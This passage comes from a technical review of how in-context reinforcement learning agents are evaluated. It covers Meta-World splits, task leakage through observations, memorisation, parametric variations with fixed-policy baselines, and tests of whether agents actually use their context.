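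The task parameter therefore consists of the positions, which are numerical, and the skill, which is only a name. Gradually changing a number cannot turn reaching for a puck into opening a window. Yu and colleagues call differences of this kind non-parametric.

The agent observes 39 numbers. They give the gripper's position and how far it is open, and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, at the current and previous steps, followed by the position of the goal. In the tests of adaptation, the benchmark replaces the goal's coordinates with zeros, so the agent must find the goal by trial and error. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a set distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

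| Protocol | Training | Test | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One skill, with 50 random object and goal positions | The same skill, with 50 held-out positions | New random draws |
| ML10 | 10 skills, with varying positions | 5 other skills | New behaviours |
| ML45 | 45 skills, with varying positions | 5 other skills | New behaviours |

In ML10 and ML45, the agent is not told which skill to perform. The positions vary because otherwise it might learn, for example, that any object in a certain place is a door. Varying them also makes the skills overlap. From some starting positions, closing a drawer looks almost the same as pushing a block. Yu and colleagues hoped this overlap would help agents to generalise.

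The five test skills in ML45 are bin-picking, box-close, door-lock, door-unlock and hand-insert. Yu and colleagues chose training skills with a similar structure to the test skills, because an agent that has never met a door is unlikely to learn to open one quickly. However, this similarity means that trained behaviours may already earn some reward on the test skills. For instance, bin-picking involves lifting an object and putting it down elsewhere, and picking and placing is one of the training skills.

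Anand and colleagues trained MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, and tested it on ML10's held-out skills without a period of adaptation. It succeeded in 26.5% of its attempts. RL², which can use its earlier episodes, had succeeded in 35.8% in Yu and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose, because MuZero learned from images for 50 million steps and RL² from exact positions for about 400 million. Still, much of RL²'s score may not have required adaptation.

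Averages over five test skills are also hard to interpret. An agent with a 40% success rate might have mastered two skills and failed at three, or been mediocre at all five. The drop from training to test scores doesn't cleanly measure generalisation either, because the two sets may differ in difficulty. PEARL, one of Yu and colleagues' agents, did better on the ML45 test skills (22%) than on the training skills (14.5%).

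### Can an agent infer a new skill from rewards?

*Vintix II* did worse on ML45 from a cold start than with demonstrations. The paper suggests this might be because it is unrealistic to expect an agent to adapt to these skills without additional information. It cites Anand et al. and Grigsby et al. in support, but both make narrower points.

Grigsby and colleagues write that learning to adapt to new skills from only 45 training skills is unrealistic without additional assumptions. They are concerned with the number of training skills, and don't claim that the rewards in the test contain too little information. Their own ML45 experiments measure performance only on the training skills.

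Anand and colleagues list several possible reasons why MuZero transferred poorly. The data behind its model came only from the training skills, its internal representation may have favoured features that mattered for those skills, and its memory covered just 15 frames. MuZero also had to discover the new reward function, and they hypothesise that the exploration this requires could be the main bottleneck.

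Another of their results suggests that the rewards contain enough information for an agent to learn the skills, given enough experience. When they continued training their agents on the test skills for 10 million steps, updating the weights, success on ML45 rose to between 77% and 82%. The rewards in these experiments were dense, so they also guided the agent through intermediate steps such as reaching for an object. *Vintix II* has frozen weights and a context of only about 4,000 steps, so it is unclear whether it can find the informative rewards quickly enough.

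Demonstrations remove most of this difficulty, because they show which object to move and where to move it. In *Vintix II*, a cold start worked about as well as demonstrations in eight of the ten domains. It fell behind on ML45 and on Bi-DexHands, a benchmark for two robot hands, both of which require new behaviours. One would expect this if the agent could not discover an unfamiliar skill on its own.

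But a demonstration also shows how to perform the skill. Success after a demonstration is evidence that an agent can imitate a new behaviour from its context, which is a form of in-context learning, but not that it can discover one by trial and error. Researchers could separate finding the goal from working out the movements by revealing only the goal, for example by restoring the goal coordinates that Meta-World sets to zero. If the agent then succeeded without a demonstration, its main problem would have been finding the goal. If it still failed, it probably could not work out the movements.

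### Different versions of the benchmark

Results on Meta-World also depend on the version used. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's developers had replaced all the reward functions without documenting the change. The per-step reward for the pick-and-place skill could reach about 1,200 in the original version but stays between 0 and 10 in the second, where rewards for the other skills have similar scales.

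Researchers had been comparing scores from the two versions as if they came from the same test. For example, on a test called MT10, where agents train and are tested on the same ten skills, a published comparison gave Soft Modularization a success rate of 71.8% and a newer method, MOORE, 88.7%. The first figure was measured with the old rewards and the second with the new ones. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods with the new rewards, Soft Modularization scored 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%.

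For agents that adapt to new skills, the effect depended on the method. MAML, which adapts by adjusting its weights, did equally well with both sets of rewards on ML10 and ML45, but RL² did much worse with the old ones. McLean and colleagues think this is because RL² receives the raw rewards as input, and their large values make training difficult. Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer also receive rewards in their context, so they could have the same problem. An agent may therefore fail on a held-out skill partly because of the scale of its rewards, even if the skill is close to those it trained on.

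McLean and colleagues' new release keeps both sets of rewards and lets users choose between them. Users can also choose their own sets of skills, so researchers could repeat an experiment with a different five skills held out each time to see how much a result depends on the standard five.

Episode length also varies between papers. *Vintix II* ends each Meta-World episode after 100 steps, while Grigsby and colleagues allow 500. The shorter limit fits more episodes into the same context and, according to *Vintix II*, still leaves enough time to complete every skill. Two papers that both report results on "ML45" may therefore have given their agents quite different opportunities to learn.

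### When the observation gives the task away

A split can be far from the training tasks and still fail to produce a learner. If the observation shows which training task is present, the network can store one policy for each task and never use its context. This is what Yin and colleagues call complete memorisation. In symbols, their condition is

$$I(\hat y^{*};\,\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*},\theta)=0$$

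where *ŷ*\* is the network's prediction, 𝒟 the examples from the task, *x*\* the query, θ the weights and *I* the mutual information. For an agent, the prediction is its action, the examples are its earlier episodes and the query is its current observation.

Ignoring the examples does no harm if the query already contains everything the network needs. An agent that can see the goal does not have to remember it. Memorisation becomes a problem when

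$$I(y^{*};\,\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*})\;\gg\;I(\hat y^{*};\,\mathcal{D}\mid x^{*},\theta),$$

which means that the correct answer *y*\* depends on the examples much more than the network's answer does.

Yin and colleagues observe that earlier methods relied on researchers to design mutually exclusive training tasks, meaning that no single function could solve all of them without using the examples. Dark Room meets this condition because the same observation at the centre requires different moves in different tasks.

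In one of their experiments, adding a label to the input was enough to break the condition. A network had to predict points on a sine wave from a few examples, and the amplitude varied from task to task. This was easy until the input included a label for the amplitude. The network then learned what each label meant and ignored the examples. On new amplitudes with random labels, one type of network had an average squared error of about 0.9. Changing the training objective to discourage memorisation reduced this to about 0.1.

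The effect was just as large when networks had to classify handwritten characters into 20 classes after one example of each. Researchers normally shuffle the labels for every task. When Yin and colleagues let each character keep the same label throughout training, MAML classified 7.8% of new characters correctly, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. With their change to the objective, it classified 83.3% correctly.

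Training scores do not reveal memorisation. When the task was to judge how far an object had turned, networks that memorised had a lower training error than those that used the examples. A better sign of memorisation was good performance on training tasks before the network had adapted to any examples. For an agent, the equivalent is a high score at the start of its first episode, when its context is empty.

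The simplest remedy is to hide whatever identifies the task. Meta-World leaves out the skill's label and the goal's position, and Headless-AD redraws the vectors that represent its actions. *Vintix II* uses one input module for all tasks with the same format, so the module doesn't reveal which of them the agent is facing. If only one task has a given format, however, the module does identify it. *Vintix II* also removed the colours from the observations in Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles in which colours mark the shapes to bring together or keep apart. On the puzzles it had trained on, the agent still performed nearly as well as its demonstrators in the first episode. Perhaps it recognised each puzzle from the arrangement of the shapes, or worked out the task from rewards early in the episode. Normalising the observations to a common range could hide differences in scale between tasks,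 but not differences in layout.

Hiding the task isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues' medical system cannot learn from shuffled prescriptions, because shuffling would break the real link between symptoms and medicines. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) adds that designing mutually exclusive tasks takes a lot of work and requires a different solution for each problem.

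Yin and colleagues' change to the objective avoids this work by making it costly to store information about training tasks in the weights. They treat the weights as random, with a learned distribution *q*, and minimise

$$\text{prediction loss}\;+\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\right)$$

where *r* is a fixed normal distribution and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far *q* has moved away from it. Memorising precise facts about every training task pushes the two apart and raises the penalty. Reading the same facts from the examples does not, because the penalty covers only weights that play no part in adapting to them. The factor β has to be neither too small, or the network still memorises, nor too large, or it can't store enough to do the task at all. In the object-turning task, this reduced one network's test error from 8.48 to 2.89. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises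 large weights throughout the network, reduced it only to 6.86.

The problem may also affect ML45, even though the agent receives no label for the skill. Grigsby and colleagues note that seeing the objects on the table once might be enough to distinguish picking and placing from opening a door. An agent could then learn 45 separate skills and use its rewards only to find the goal in each. It would learn to adapt to new positions but get no practice in working out an unknown skill. Yu and colleagues similarly warned that a network given images will memorise the training tasks if it can recognise the task from an image.

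### When the goal moves at every reset

Earlier episodes are useful only if they contain information about the current one. In ML1, the agent should find the hidden goal in its first attempts and go straight to it in later ones, so the goal must stay in the same place across episodes. *Vintix II* reports that two earlier generalist agents, *Vintix* and *REGENT*, took their Meta-World set-up from an older agent, *JAT*, in which the goal moved between episodes in both the training data and the tests.

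If each new position is independent of the previous ones, then for the goal *g<sub>k</sub>* in episode *k* and the earlier episodes τ<sub>1</sub>, …, τ<sub>k−1</sub>,

$$I(g_k;\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{k-1})=0 .$$

Even a perfect learner would know no more about the goal at the start of its tenth episode than at the start of its first. It could still use earlier episodes to identify the skill or learn how objects move, but it could not show the kind of adaptation ML1 is supposed to measure. A score that stays flat across episodes would therefore not be evidence that it cannot learn. Training on such data also does not teach a network to remember where the goal was.

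*Vintix II* corrected this by keeping the goal in one place across resets, when collecting data and when testing. Its training data therefore contained far fewer goal positions than the earlier agents' data. The test goals did not appear in training, and the paper argues that having fewer training positions made its test harder.

However, the correction may make the test easier in one respect when the agent is given demonstrations. A demonstration with the same goal as the test episode shows where the object should end up, so the agent can aim for that place. When the goal moves between episodes, the demonstration shows only how to perform the skill. Prompted scores under the corrected rule are therefore not directly comparable with those from the earlier set-up.

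Whether a reset is a fault depends on what the researchers want to measure. In another experiment, Grigsby and colleagues deliberately changed the task between attempts. Their agent had to play 27 games, many of which tested its memory. It could use its first attempt to find out which game it was playing, and only the second attempt counted. The second attempt used a new variant of the same game, so that the agent could benefit from what it had learned about the game but not from remembered answers.

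## What does success under changed parameters show?

A parametric variation changes one or more numbers in a task that the agent trained on and keeps everything else the same. For example, gravity might become 10% stronger while a walking robot's body and reward function stay the same. These tests are easy to build, and researchers know exactly how large the change is. However, an agent can pass them without adapting if its trained behaviour still works after the change.

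### How to build a variation

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on 87 tasks with Algorithm Distillation, then tested it on two sets of variations. One set came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the agent had learned 11 standard tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. The researchers raised the viscosity of the surrounding medium from 0 to 0.05 and 0.1, and made gravity 10% stronger or weaker. The other set came from Industrial-Benchmark, which simulates machines such as gas turbines. A number called the setpoint affects how the machine responds to its controls and how random its behaviour is. The agent trained on setpoints from 0 to 75, in steps of 5, and was tested on setpoints from 80 to 100.

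The choice of parameter matters because some changes hardly affect the task. The arm in MuJoCo's Reacher task moves in a horizontal plane, so it should work much the same in any gravity. A score under changed gravity is therefore almost no evidence of whether a learner adapts.

It also matters whether the agent can observe the changed parameter. Polubarov and colleagues describe gravity and viscosity as unobservable, so the agent can detect a change only from how its body responds to its actions. The setpoint may be observable. It is normally one of six quantities a controller can observe in Industrial-Benchmark, and the Vintix agent also receives six. If the agent can observe the setpoint directly, it does not need its context to identify the variation, although normalising the observations may hide the value.

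Finally, the test setpoints lie outside the training range, so the agent has to extrapolate. Gravity and viscosity had no training range, because each MuJoCo task used a single fixed value for each. Training never required the agent to infer the strength of gravity, so it put little pressure on the agent to learn how.

From a cold start, the agent came close to its demonstrators on both sets. It needed more episodes to do so in the modified MuJoCo tasks than in the original ones. On the five unseen setpoints, its normalised scores were between 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 is the score of that setpoint's demonstrator. Its average on the 16 trained setpoints was about the same.

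The rise in MuJoCo scores for Polubarov and colleagues' agent may reflect adaptation to the new physics, but the training data could produce a rise without it. The researchers made the agent's learning histories by gradually removing random noise from a demonstrator's actions, a version of Zisman and colleagues' method. An agent trained on such histories starts clumsily and becomes more skilful even in familiar tasks. In changed gravity, it may only be progressing towards the behaviour it learned for normal gravity.

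### When a fixed policy is enough

When the physics changes, a fixed policy used for comparison has to ignore earlier steps in the current episode as well as earlier episodes, because a few steps can reveal the change.

Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) made this comparison on four control tasks in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their adaptive policies inferred the current setting from recent transitions. Their fixed policy trained on the same range of settings but had no information about which one was present.

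The result depended heavily on which parameter varied. In Cartpole, another pole-balancing task, the time between the agent's observations varied, and the fixed policy collected slightly more reward over the course of training than the paper's own adaptive method (287,170 against 285,528). In MountainCar, the power of the car's engine varied and could be negative, which reversed the direction each action pushed the car. No single response to an observation can work for both signs. The fixed policy collected only 1,722, while the adaptive method reached 510,677 and a policy that could see the engine power reached 1,104,599.

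Ndir and colleagues tested their adaptive agent on settings absent from training, using a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is the score of an agent trained only on the default setting. Their agent scored between 1.04 and 1.09 on Cartpole and on a four-legged robot with a changed body mass, only slightly better than the agent trained on one setting. On a third task, swinging up a pendulum, it scored 1.01 for lengths within the training range and −0.03 for lengths outside it. The longest pendulum in training was 1.58, and the test lengths ran up to 10.

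One way to measure the contribution of adaptation is to compare the agent's advantage over the best fixed policy with the largest advantage that training on the variation could give:

$$A(c)\;=\;\frac{J_c(\text{agent})-J_c(\pi_{\text{fixed}})}{J_c(\pi_{\text{retrained}})-J_c(\pi_{\text{fixed}})}$$

As before, *J<sub>c</sub>* is the expected return in task *c*, which is now the variation. The policy π<sub>fixed</sub> is the best fixed policy that researchers can train without using the variation, and π<sub>retrained</sub> is a policy they train on the variation itself. A value of 0 means the agent did no better than a policy that cannot adapt, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the variation. The value can also be negative.

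When the two reference policies score almost the same, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is mostly noise. The variation is then a poor test of adaptation, and researchers should choose a larger change or a different parameter. For a fair comparison, the fixed policy also needs a network of similar size and the same training data. If researchers train several fixed policies, they should pick the best one before looking at the test scores.

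A high value of *A* would not be enough to rule out task recognition. Researchers would also have to compare the agent with the best of its trained behaviours, as in the measure Δ.

Polubarov and colleagues trained a copy of their network on expert demonstrations alone, which could serve as a comparison. On MuJoCo, the copy's normalised score stayed at about 0.8 from episode to episode, while the main agent reached 0.97. They do not report how the copy performed under changed gravity or viscosity.

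### The inverted pendulum

The later model in *Vintix II* was tested on the same MuJoCo variations, and its results show how much depends on the reference policies. In the InvertedPendulum task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls, up to 1,000. Both the demonstrator and the agent earned 1,000 in the original task, but the demonstrator's average fell to 222.2 under the changed settings.

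From a cold start, the agent's normalised score under the changed settings was 0.8. A random policy earned 5.2, so the agent's actual return was about

$$5.2 + 0.8\times(222.2-5.2)\;\approx\;179 .$$

The agent dropped the pole after about 179 steps, although its score of 0.8 makes it look as if it nearly solved the task. If a policy trained for the new settings could keep the pole up for all 1,000 steps, the agent kept it up for less than a fifth of the possible time.

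The value of *A* depends on where the 222 came from. According to both papers' appendices, the MuJoCo demonstrators learned by imitating recordings of expert agents. Neither appendix states whether the researchers retrained the demonstrators for the changed gravity and viscosity, so there are two cases to consider.

| Demonstrator under the changed settings | Fixed policy's score | Retrained policy's score | Value of *A* |
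|---|---|---|---|
| The original policy, without retraining | At least 222 | Unknown, at most 1,000 | Negative; about −0.06 with scores of 222 and 1,000 |
| A policy retrained for the changes | Unknown | 222 | About 0.65 if the fixed policy scores 100; 0 if it scores 179 |

In the first case, the agent did worse than a policy that could not adapt. A fixed policy designed to tolerate changes might score above 222, which would make the comparison even less favourable to the agent. In the second case, the agent may have adapted quite well, but we would need the original policy's score to know.

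The drop to 222 seems more likely to reflect a brittle demonstrator than a task that had become impossible. The speed at which an unsupported pole starts to tip scales with the square root of gravity, so a 10% change in gravity alters it by only about 5%. A policy trained for the new settings could probably cope with that. On the double pendulum, which is harder to balance, the same kinds of change lowered the score by only about 1% of the reference score.

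Demonstrations did not help either. The agent's normalised score was 0.6 with the demonstrator's episodes in its context and 0.8 without them, although scores vary enough between runs that the difference may be chance. If the demonstrator kept dropping the pole, its episodes would not have shown the agent how to keep it upright.

Ant, a four-legged walking robot, is a less extreme example. The demonstrator's score dropped from about 6,420 to 4,990, and the agent's normalised score was 1.0. If the demonstrator was the original one, a perfect copy of its old behaviour would also score 1.0, and *A* would be about 0. If the demonstrator was retrained and the original policy did worse, *A* would be about 1. The same normalised score could therefore mean no adaptation or complete adaptation. The standard deviation of the demonstrator's score also rose from 17 to 2,058, probably because it walked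 well in some runs and fell in others. This again suggests that the demonstrator was not retrained for the new physics.

The reference score fell by a third for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and changed by less than 6% in the other eight MuJoCo tasks. If the demonstrators were the original ones, the changes barely affected them in those eight tasks, and an agent had very little to gain by adapting.

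The setpoint results are easier to interpret. Both papers describe training a separate demonstrator for each industrial task, so the reference at setpoint 100 probably comes from a policy trained at that setpoint. This gives the retrained policy's score, −562 in the first Vintix paper. The agent's normalised score of 0.97 corresponds to about −575. The fixed policy's score is missing, but running the demonstrator for setpoint 75 at setpoint 100 would give a first estimate. If that demonstrator also scored about −575, the agent would have gained nothing by adapting.

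### Racing a hundred unfamiliar cars

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, included a fixed policy in their experiments with the racing game Gran Turismo 7, which has about 500 cars. An algorithm ranked the cars by how unusual their mass, size, drivetrain and other features were. The agents trained on the most ordinary 80% and were tested on the other 100 or so, including a tiny racing kart and a heavy pickup truck.

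Their method, SPARC, trains two policies together. One sees the car's features and compresses them into a short vector *z*. The other sees only the last 50 observations and actions, *h*, and learns to produce the same vector from them by minimising

$$\lVert \phi(h)-\psi(c)\rVert^2 ,$$

where *c* stands for the car's features, ψ is the network that compresses them and φ is the network that reads the history. Only the second policy drives in the test, with frozen weights. Its context is short, contains no rewards and empties at the start of each episode. SPARC can therefore adapt to how a car handles, but it has no way to learn a new goal.

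The table compares SPARC with a fixed policy, a policy that receives the same history but trains without the car's features, and a policy that receives the features but no history. Each cell gives the share of cars or settings in which the agent completed a lap, followed by the ratio of its lap time to that of the game's built-in driver. Lower ratios are better, and an unfinished lap counts as 2.

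| Test | Fixed policy | History only | SPARC | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen cars, Grand Valley | 95.2%; 1.064 | 92.6%; 1.083 | 98.1%; 1.049 | 90.9%; 1.135 |
| Unseen cars, Nürburgring | 81.9%; 1.175 | 86.7%; 1.120 | 89.0%; 1.120 | 89.6%; 1.118 |
| Unseen cars, Catalunya Rallycross | 100%; 0.956 | 99.3%; 0.955 | 100%; 0.963 | 85.3%; 1.135 |
| One car with unseen engine power and mass | 98.8%; 1.013 | 98.3%; 1.014 | 99.9%; 0.991 | 99.3%; 0.996 |
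| Unseen cars on Grand Valley after a physics update | 74.8%; 1.291 | 72.8%; 1.293 | 97.1%; 1.074 | 91.3%; 1.127 |

SPARC finished a lap with 98% of the unseen cars on Grand Valley, but the fixed policy finished with 95%, so SPARC's high completion rate is weak evidence of adaptation. On the short rallycross track, the fixed policy finished with every car and was slightly faster than SPARC. Adaptation made more difference on the Nürburgring, where SPARC's completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than the fixed policy's. That track is 25 kilometres long, which gives a driver many more chances to crash.

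The test with one car is a parametric variation in the strict sense. Grooten and colleagues varied the car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of their normal values in training, and between 50% and 150% in the test. Even outside the training range, the fixed policy failed in only about 1 setting in 80. SPARC's advantage over its closest rival was mostly in settings with low mass and high engine power, where the car is hardest to control. This advantage is hard to see in an average over the whole grid, because most settings are easy for every method.

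The largest difference appeared after the game's developers altered its physics in March 2025, a change the researchers had not designed. Agents trained on the old version drove in the new one without further training. On Grand Valley, the fixed policy's completion rate with unseen cars fell from 93% to 75%, while SPARC's fell only from 98% to 97%. With familiar cars, the fixed policy's rate fell from 100% to 89%.

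This is good evidence that SPARC can handle changes that an ordinary fixed policy cannot, but it is less clear that it does so by inferring them from context. The features-only policy lost just 2 percentage points with unseen cars, although it had no history and no information about the update. The history-only policy lost 21 points. Training with the car's features may therefore have made SPARC's driving more robust, regardless of what it infers from context. Replacing its history with one from another car, or from the old physics, would show how much it relies on context.

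Grooten and colleagues also tested simulated MuJoCo robots in winds up to twice as strong as in training. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SPARC's average return was 10,018, compared with 5,725 for the fixed policy. The averages were 1,348 and 1,274 on Hopper, and 2,528 and 2,496 on Walker2d, with both differences within the variation between runs. So adaptation may help only one robot even when the same kind of change affects all of them.

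None of these experiments gives a value of *A*, because nobody trained a separate policy for each unseen car or wind. The features-only policy has the true parameters, but it is not a reliable substitute for those separate policies. It finished with fewer unseen cars than the fixed policy on two of the three tracks and did worse than SPARC on HalfCheetah, so knowing a parameter evidently does not guarantee that a policy responds well to values it never trained on.

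### Small changes to familiar scenes

In the experiments so far, fixed policies often performed surprisingly well under changed parameters. Robot policies that work from camera images can be much more fragile. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. A common benchmark, LIBERO, has a simulated arm handle household objects. Its standard evaluation uses the training tasks with only slightly different starting positions.

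Two benchmarks from 2025, *LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus*, make further changes to these scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* varies the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates above 90% on the standard test could fall to 0%. Some models still made the same grasping movement after an unrelated object had replaced the target, and their actions stayed the same when the instruction was meaningless text. *LIBERO-Plus* found that modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the arm, could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. It also found that models tended to ignore their instructions.

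Most of these policies receive no earlier attempts or demonstrations during the test, so they are not in-context learners, and their failures are not evidence that in-context learning fails. The failures do show that a policy can score above 90% on a benchmark by repeating movements from its training data, as long as the test scenes are similar enough to the training scenes. An agent with a context could also score well this way.

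Some failures are better evidence of memorised movements than others. A new camera angle changes every pixel of the image, so a model might fail because it no longer recognises where things are. That explanation is less likely when the model reaches for an object that is no longer there, especially if it performs the old movement smoothly from start to finish.

Unlike hidden gravity, a moved or replaced object is visible in the current image, so a competent fixed policy could respond to it without learning from experience. To test an in-context learner with the same scenes, researchers could let it make several attempts after each change. If it repeated the old movement every time, despite the failed attempts in its context, that would be strong evidence of recall.

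## How can one tell whether the agent uses its context?

A robot that keeps reaching for a missing object is evidently ignoring its context. Usually the signs are less clear, so researchers change the context and check whether the behaviour changes too. The table lists the main tests, all of which leave the weights frozen.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a clear result excludes |
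|---|---|---|---|
| Return over episodes from a cold start | The agent's experience of the task | The task | A rise excludes behaviour that is the same in every episode |
| Empty against filled context | Whether the context contains any experience | The task and the current observation | A better score with the filled context excludes any policy that ignores its context |
| Context from another task | The task that the experience comes from | The test task and the length of the context | A worse score excludes an effect of length alone |
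| Shuffled or reversed rewards | The rewards in the context | The observations and actions in the context | A worse score excludes imitation that ignores rewards |
| Actions separated from outcomes | Which action goes with which outcome | The recorded actions and outcomes themselves | A worse score excludes reliance on the scenes or the actions alone |
| Retrieval baseline | The method that uses the context | The context and the test | Beating the baseline excludes copying from the most similar past experience |

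An agent that only recognises trained tasks could pass all these tests, so researchers still need to compare it with the best trained behaviour.

### Why a rising curve is not enough

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, explain mathematically why recognition and learning produce similar curves. They studied world models, which are networks that predict what an environment will do next instead of choosing actions. For an unseen environment, they derived these upper limits on the prediction error:

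$$\text{recognition:}\;\;\min\!\left[\frac{\alpha\,(N-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\;D\right]+B \qquad\qquad \text{learning:}\;\;\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here *T* is the length of the context, *N* the number of training environments, *D* the largest difference between any two of them and α a constant. The factor κ grows with the number of possible states, actions and observations. *B*, the best-matching error, is the error that remains if the model picks the closest training environment and predicts as if it were in that environment.

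Both limits fall as the context grows, so a rising curve fits either explanation. But the limits settle at different levels, because recognition cannot remove *B*. The level at which the curve flattens is therefore more informative than its slope.

Wang and colleagues checked this on simulated poles balanced on carts, which varied in gravity, masses and pole length. For each of 130 unseen cart-poles, they calculated *B* by applying the true physics of every training environment and keeping the smallest error. After 100 steps of context, the largest errors of a model trained on four cart-poles were close to *B*. The largest errors of models trained on more cart-poles fell below *B*, which a model cannot achieve by picking a single stored environment.

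A rising curve in Algorithm Distillation could have another explanation, because Laskin and colleagues trained the network on learning histories that already show improvement. The network might recognise a familiar task at once, infer from its own poor actions that it is early in a history, and then reproduce the usual improvement. Its score would rise even though it had learned nothing new about the task.

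The shape of the curve depends on the histories. According to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), in-context learning becomes unstable if researchers keep too few episodes of each history. But this would also happen to a network that was really learning, since sparse histories are harder to learn from. The sampling method may also affect the curve. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's in-context RL paper* suggests that good behaviour may be less random than bad behaviour, so making the network's choices less random would favour success.

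Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added to each transition in their training data the average return of the policy that produced it, which shows how far that policy's training had progressed. During the test, the network predicts this number and adds it to its context. Both predicting the number and receiving it as input improved the results. This fits either explanation, because the number could help a network to learn the task or to keep its place in a familiar pattern of improvement.

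A Decision-Pretrained Transformer has no improvement to copy from its training data, because its labels are always the best actions. *Vintix II* also shuffles the transitions in the context, which removes any sign of progress over time. However, on the training tasks in four of the ten domains, its agent performed close to the level of its demonstrators from the first episode, so there was very little improvement across episodes to interpret.

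### Emptying the context or changing its rewards

A simple test is to compare the agent's scores with an empty context and a full one, but a low score with an empty context may only mean that the network was never trained with one. The context also starts to fill after the agent's first step, so researchers have to clear it at every step to test behaviour without context over a full episode.

Changing the rewards tests whether the agent uses them as feedback. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) gave models their own earlier attempts at a task with true rewards, reversed rewards (so that the best attempt appeared worst), random rewards or no rewards. The models did better than they did without any context, and the rewards made little difference. Because each model wrote its own attempts, the contexts could have differed in more than their rewards, but a second experiment with fixed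 attempts gave the same result. The improvement evidently came from seeing the attempts.

*PARL* (2025) reports the opposite for a language-model agent, which failed to learn effectively in any of its tasks when its context contained random rewards. The detailed scores are less clear. In a taxi game, the agent averaged −697 with its true history, −808 with random rewards and −569 with no history. The effect of corrupting a context is hard to interpret unless the intact context improves performance. Here the true history made performance worse, so the further drop with random rewards is not evidence that the agent had learned from the true ones.

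The result also depends on whether anything in the context besides the rewards shows success. In Dark Room, only the reward indicates the goal, so reversing it would mislead even an agent that simply returns to where it last received a reward. If the observations already show which attempts succeeded, an agent can learn without using the rewards. Reversed rewards are more useful than random ones, because an agent that learns from them should start to seek the worst outcome, whereas many kinds of agent would do badly with random rewards.

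### Hidden rules in a visual world

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong et al., 2026) runs several of these tests on the same models. The world model receives an image of a 17 × 17 grid with obstacles and predicts where an agent will be after one of five commands (up, down, left, right or wait). A hidden rule changes what the commands do, for example by rotating every direction by 90° or adding a wind that pushes the agent one cell south. The image does not show which rule applies, so the model has to infer it from up to 256 transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. The transitions come from random actions and contain no rewards, so they don't show an agent improving that the model could copy.

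The researchers trained the model on nine single rules, froze it and tested it on ten unseen pairs of rules. Its accuracy rose from 31.6% with an empty context to 69.3% with 256 transitions. Training had included empty contexts, so unfamiliar input does not explain the low initial accuracy.

Yan and colleagues changed the contents of the context in separate measurements on the same kind of pairs. They also used the model to navigate, with a planner that simulates sequences of actions and picks one that seems to lead to the goal.

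| Context | Prediction accuracy | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Correct rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rule, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Actions moved to other transitions | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| Next images moved to other transitions | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |
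| Transitions in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |

Transitions from a different layout helped as much as those from the same layout, so the model was not just remembering where the obstacles were. Filling the context with copies of one transition helped little, and transitions that followed a wrong rule did harm, so a full context was not enough by itself. Moving the actions to other transitions removed most of the benefit. Some remained, perhaps because pairs of images still show a wind without the right actions. Reversing the order of the transitions could not matter, because the network receives no information about order.

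In another experiment, Yan and colleagues tested the retrieval baseline when one setting of a rule, such as one angle of rotation, was missing from training. The baseline uses the model's own image encoder to find the transition in the context that most resembles the current situation. It then copies the outcome of that transition or applies the same change to the current image. Averaged over 13 missing settings, accuracy was 39% with an empty context, 59% with the baseline and 91% with the model. The model beat the baseline on every setting, so it did more than copy the nearest example.

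It is harder to tell whether the agent was also doing more than recognising trained rules. When the 90° rotation was missing from training, context raised accuracy on it from 33.9% to 98.9%. Picking one stored rule cannot explain this, because the closest rule in training gets only two of the four directions right. But the agent could appear to learn the rotation by combining the six rules that each get a different pair of directions right. If it took a majority vote among them, the right direction would get three votes for every command and each wrong direction would get one.

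The unseen pairs raise a similar doubt. In six of the ten, one of the two rules applies only in some situations, such as when the agent hits a wall and bounces. A model that recognised only the other rule would still predict many moves correctly. Some of the rise to 69.3% may have come from such partial recognition. Comparing the accuracy on each pair with that of the best single rule would show how much.

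The evidence for recognition is strong for one setting missing from training. Its rule was a gate that blocked horizontal moves in even-numbered rows, and training had included gates in odd rows and in columns. Context raised overall accuracy from 66.8% to 87.3%, but on the 507 queries where the gate blocked a move, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 0.4% because the model predicted that the agent would pass through.

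The gate blocked about 12.4% of the 4,096 queries each model answered for this rule. A model that always predicted ordinary movement would get the remaining 87.6% right, almost exactly the observed score. With more evidence, the model had converged on the closest rule from training with near certainty. The overall accuracy makes this look like successful adaptation.

The model also did worse in a task with continuous movement. After training with forces of 2 and 3 units in either direction, it had to pick the right future image from 64 candidates when the force was 4. Context raised its accuracy from 11.7% to 32.9%.

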